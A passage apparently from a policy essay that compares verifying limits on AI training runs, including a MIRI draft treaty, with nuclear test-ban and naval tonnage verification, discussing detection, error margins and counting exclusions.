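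A nuclear test is also a single event that sends a signal around the world. The office thought no one could credibly muffle a test above 10 kilotons in an underground cavity, so the main problem at 150 kilotons was measuring explosions that everyone could detect. A training run lasts for weeks or months, can stop and restart, and may share a building with thousands of chips doing permitted work. Inspectors first have to find the run and then decide which chip-hours belong to it.

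Drafters could copy the test-ban treaty's provisions for unintended breaches, which negotiators included because nuclear devices often explode with a slightly different yield than their designers predicted. A similar clause would suit the MIRI draft, which sets no margin of error for estimates of a training run's size.

Tonnage and counts of model operations both depend on agreed exclusions. Counting recomputation or synthetic data can change a developer's total, much as counting fuel changed a ship's. But a warship stays in service for decades, and an inspector with access could weigh it at any time, allowing for the fuel on board. A finished AI model contains no comparable record of the computing that produced it, and by the time an inspector arrives, the chips may be running something else.
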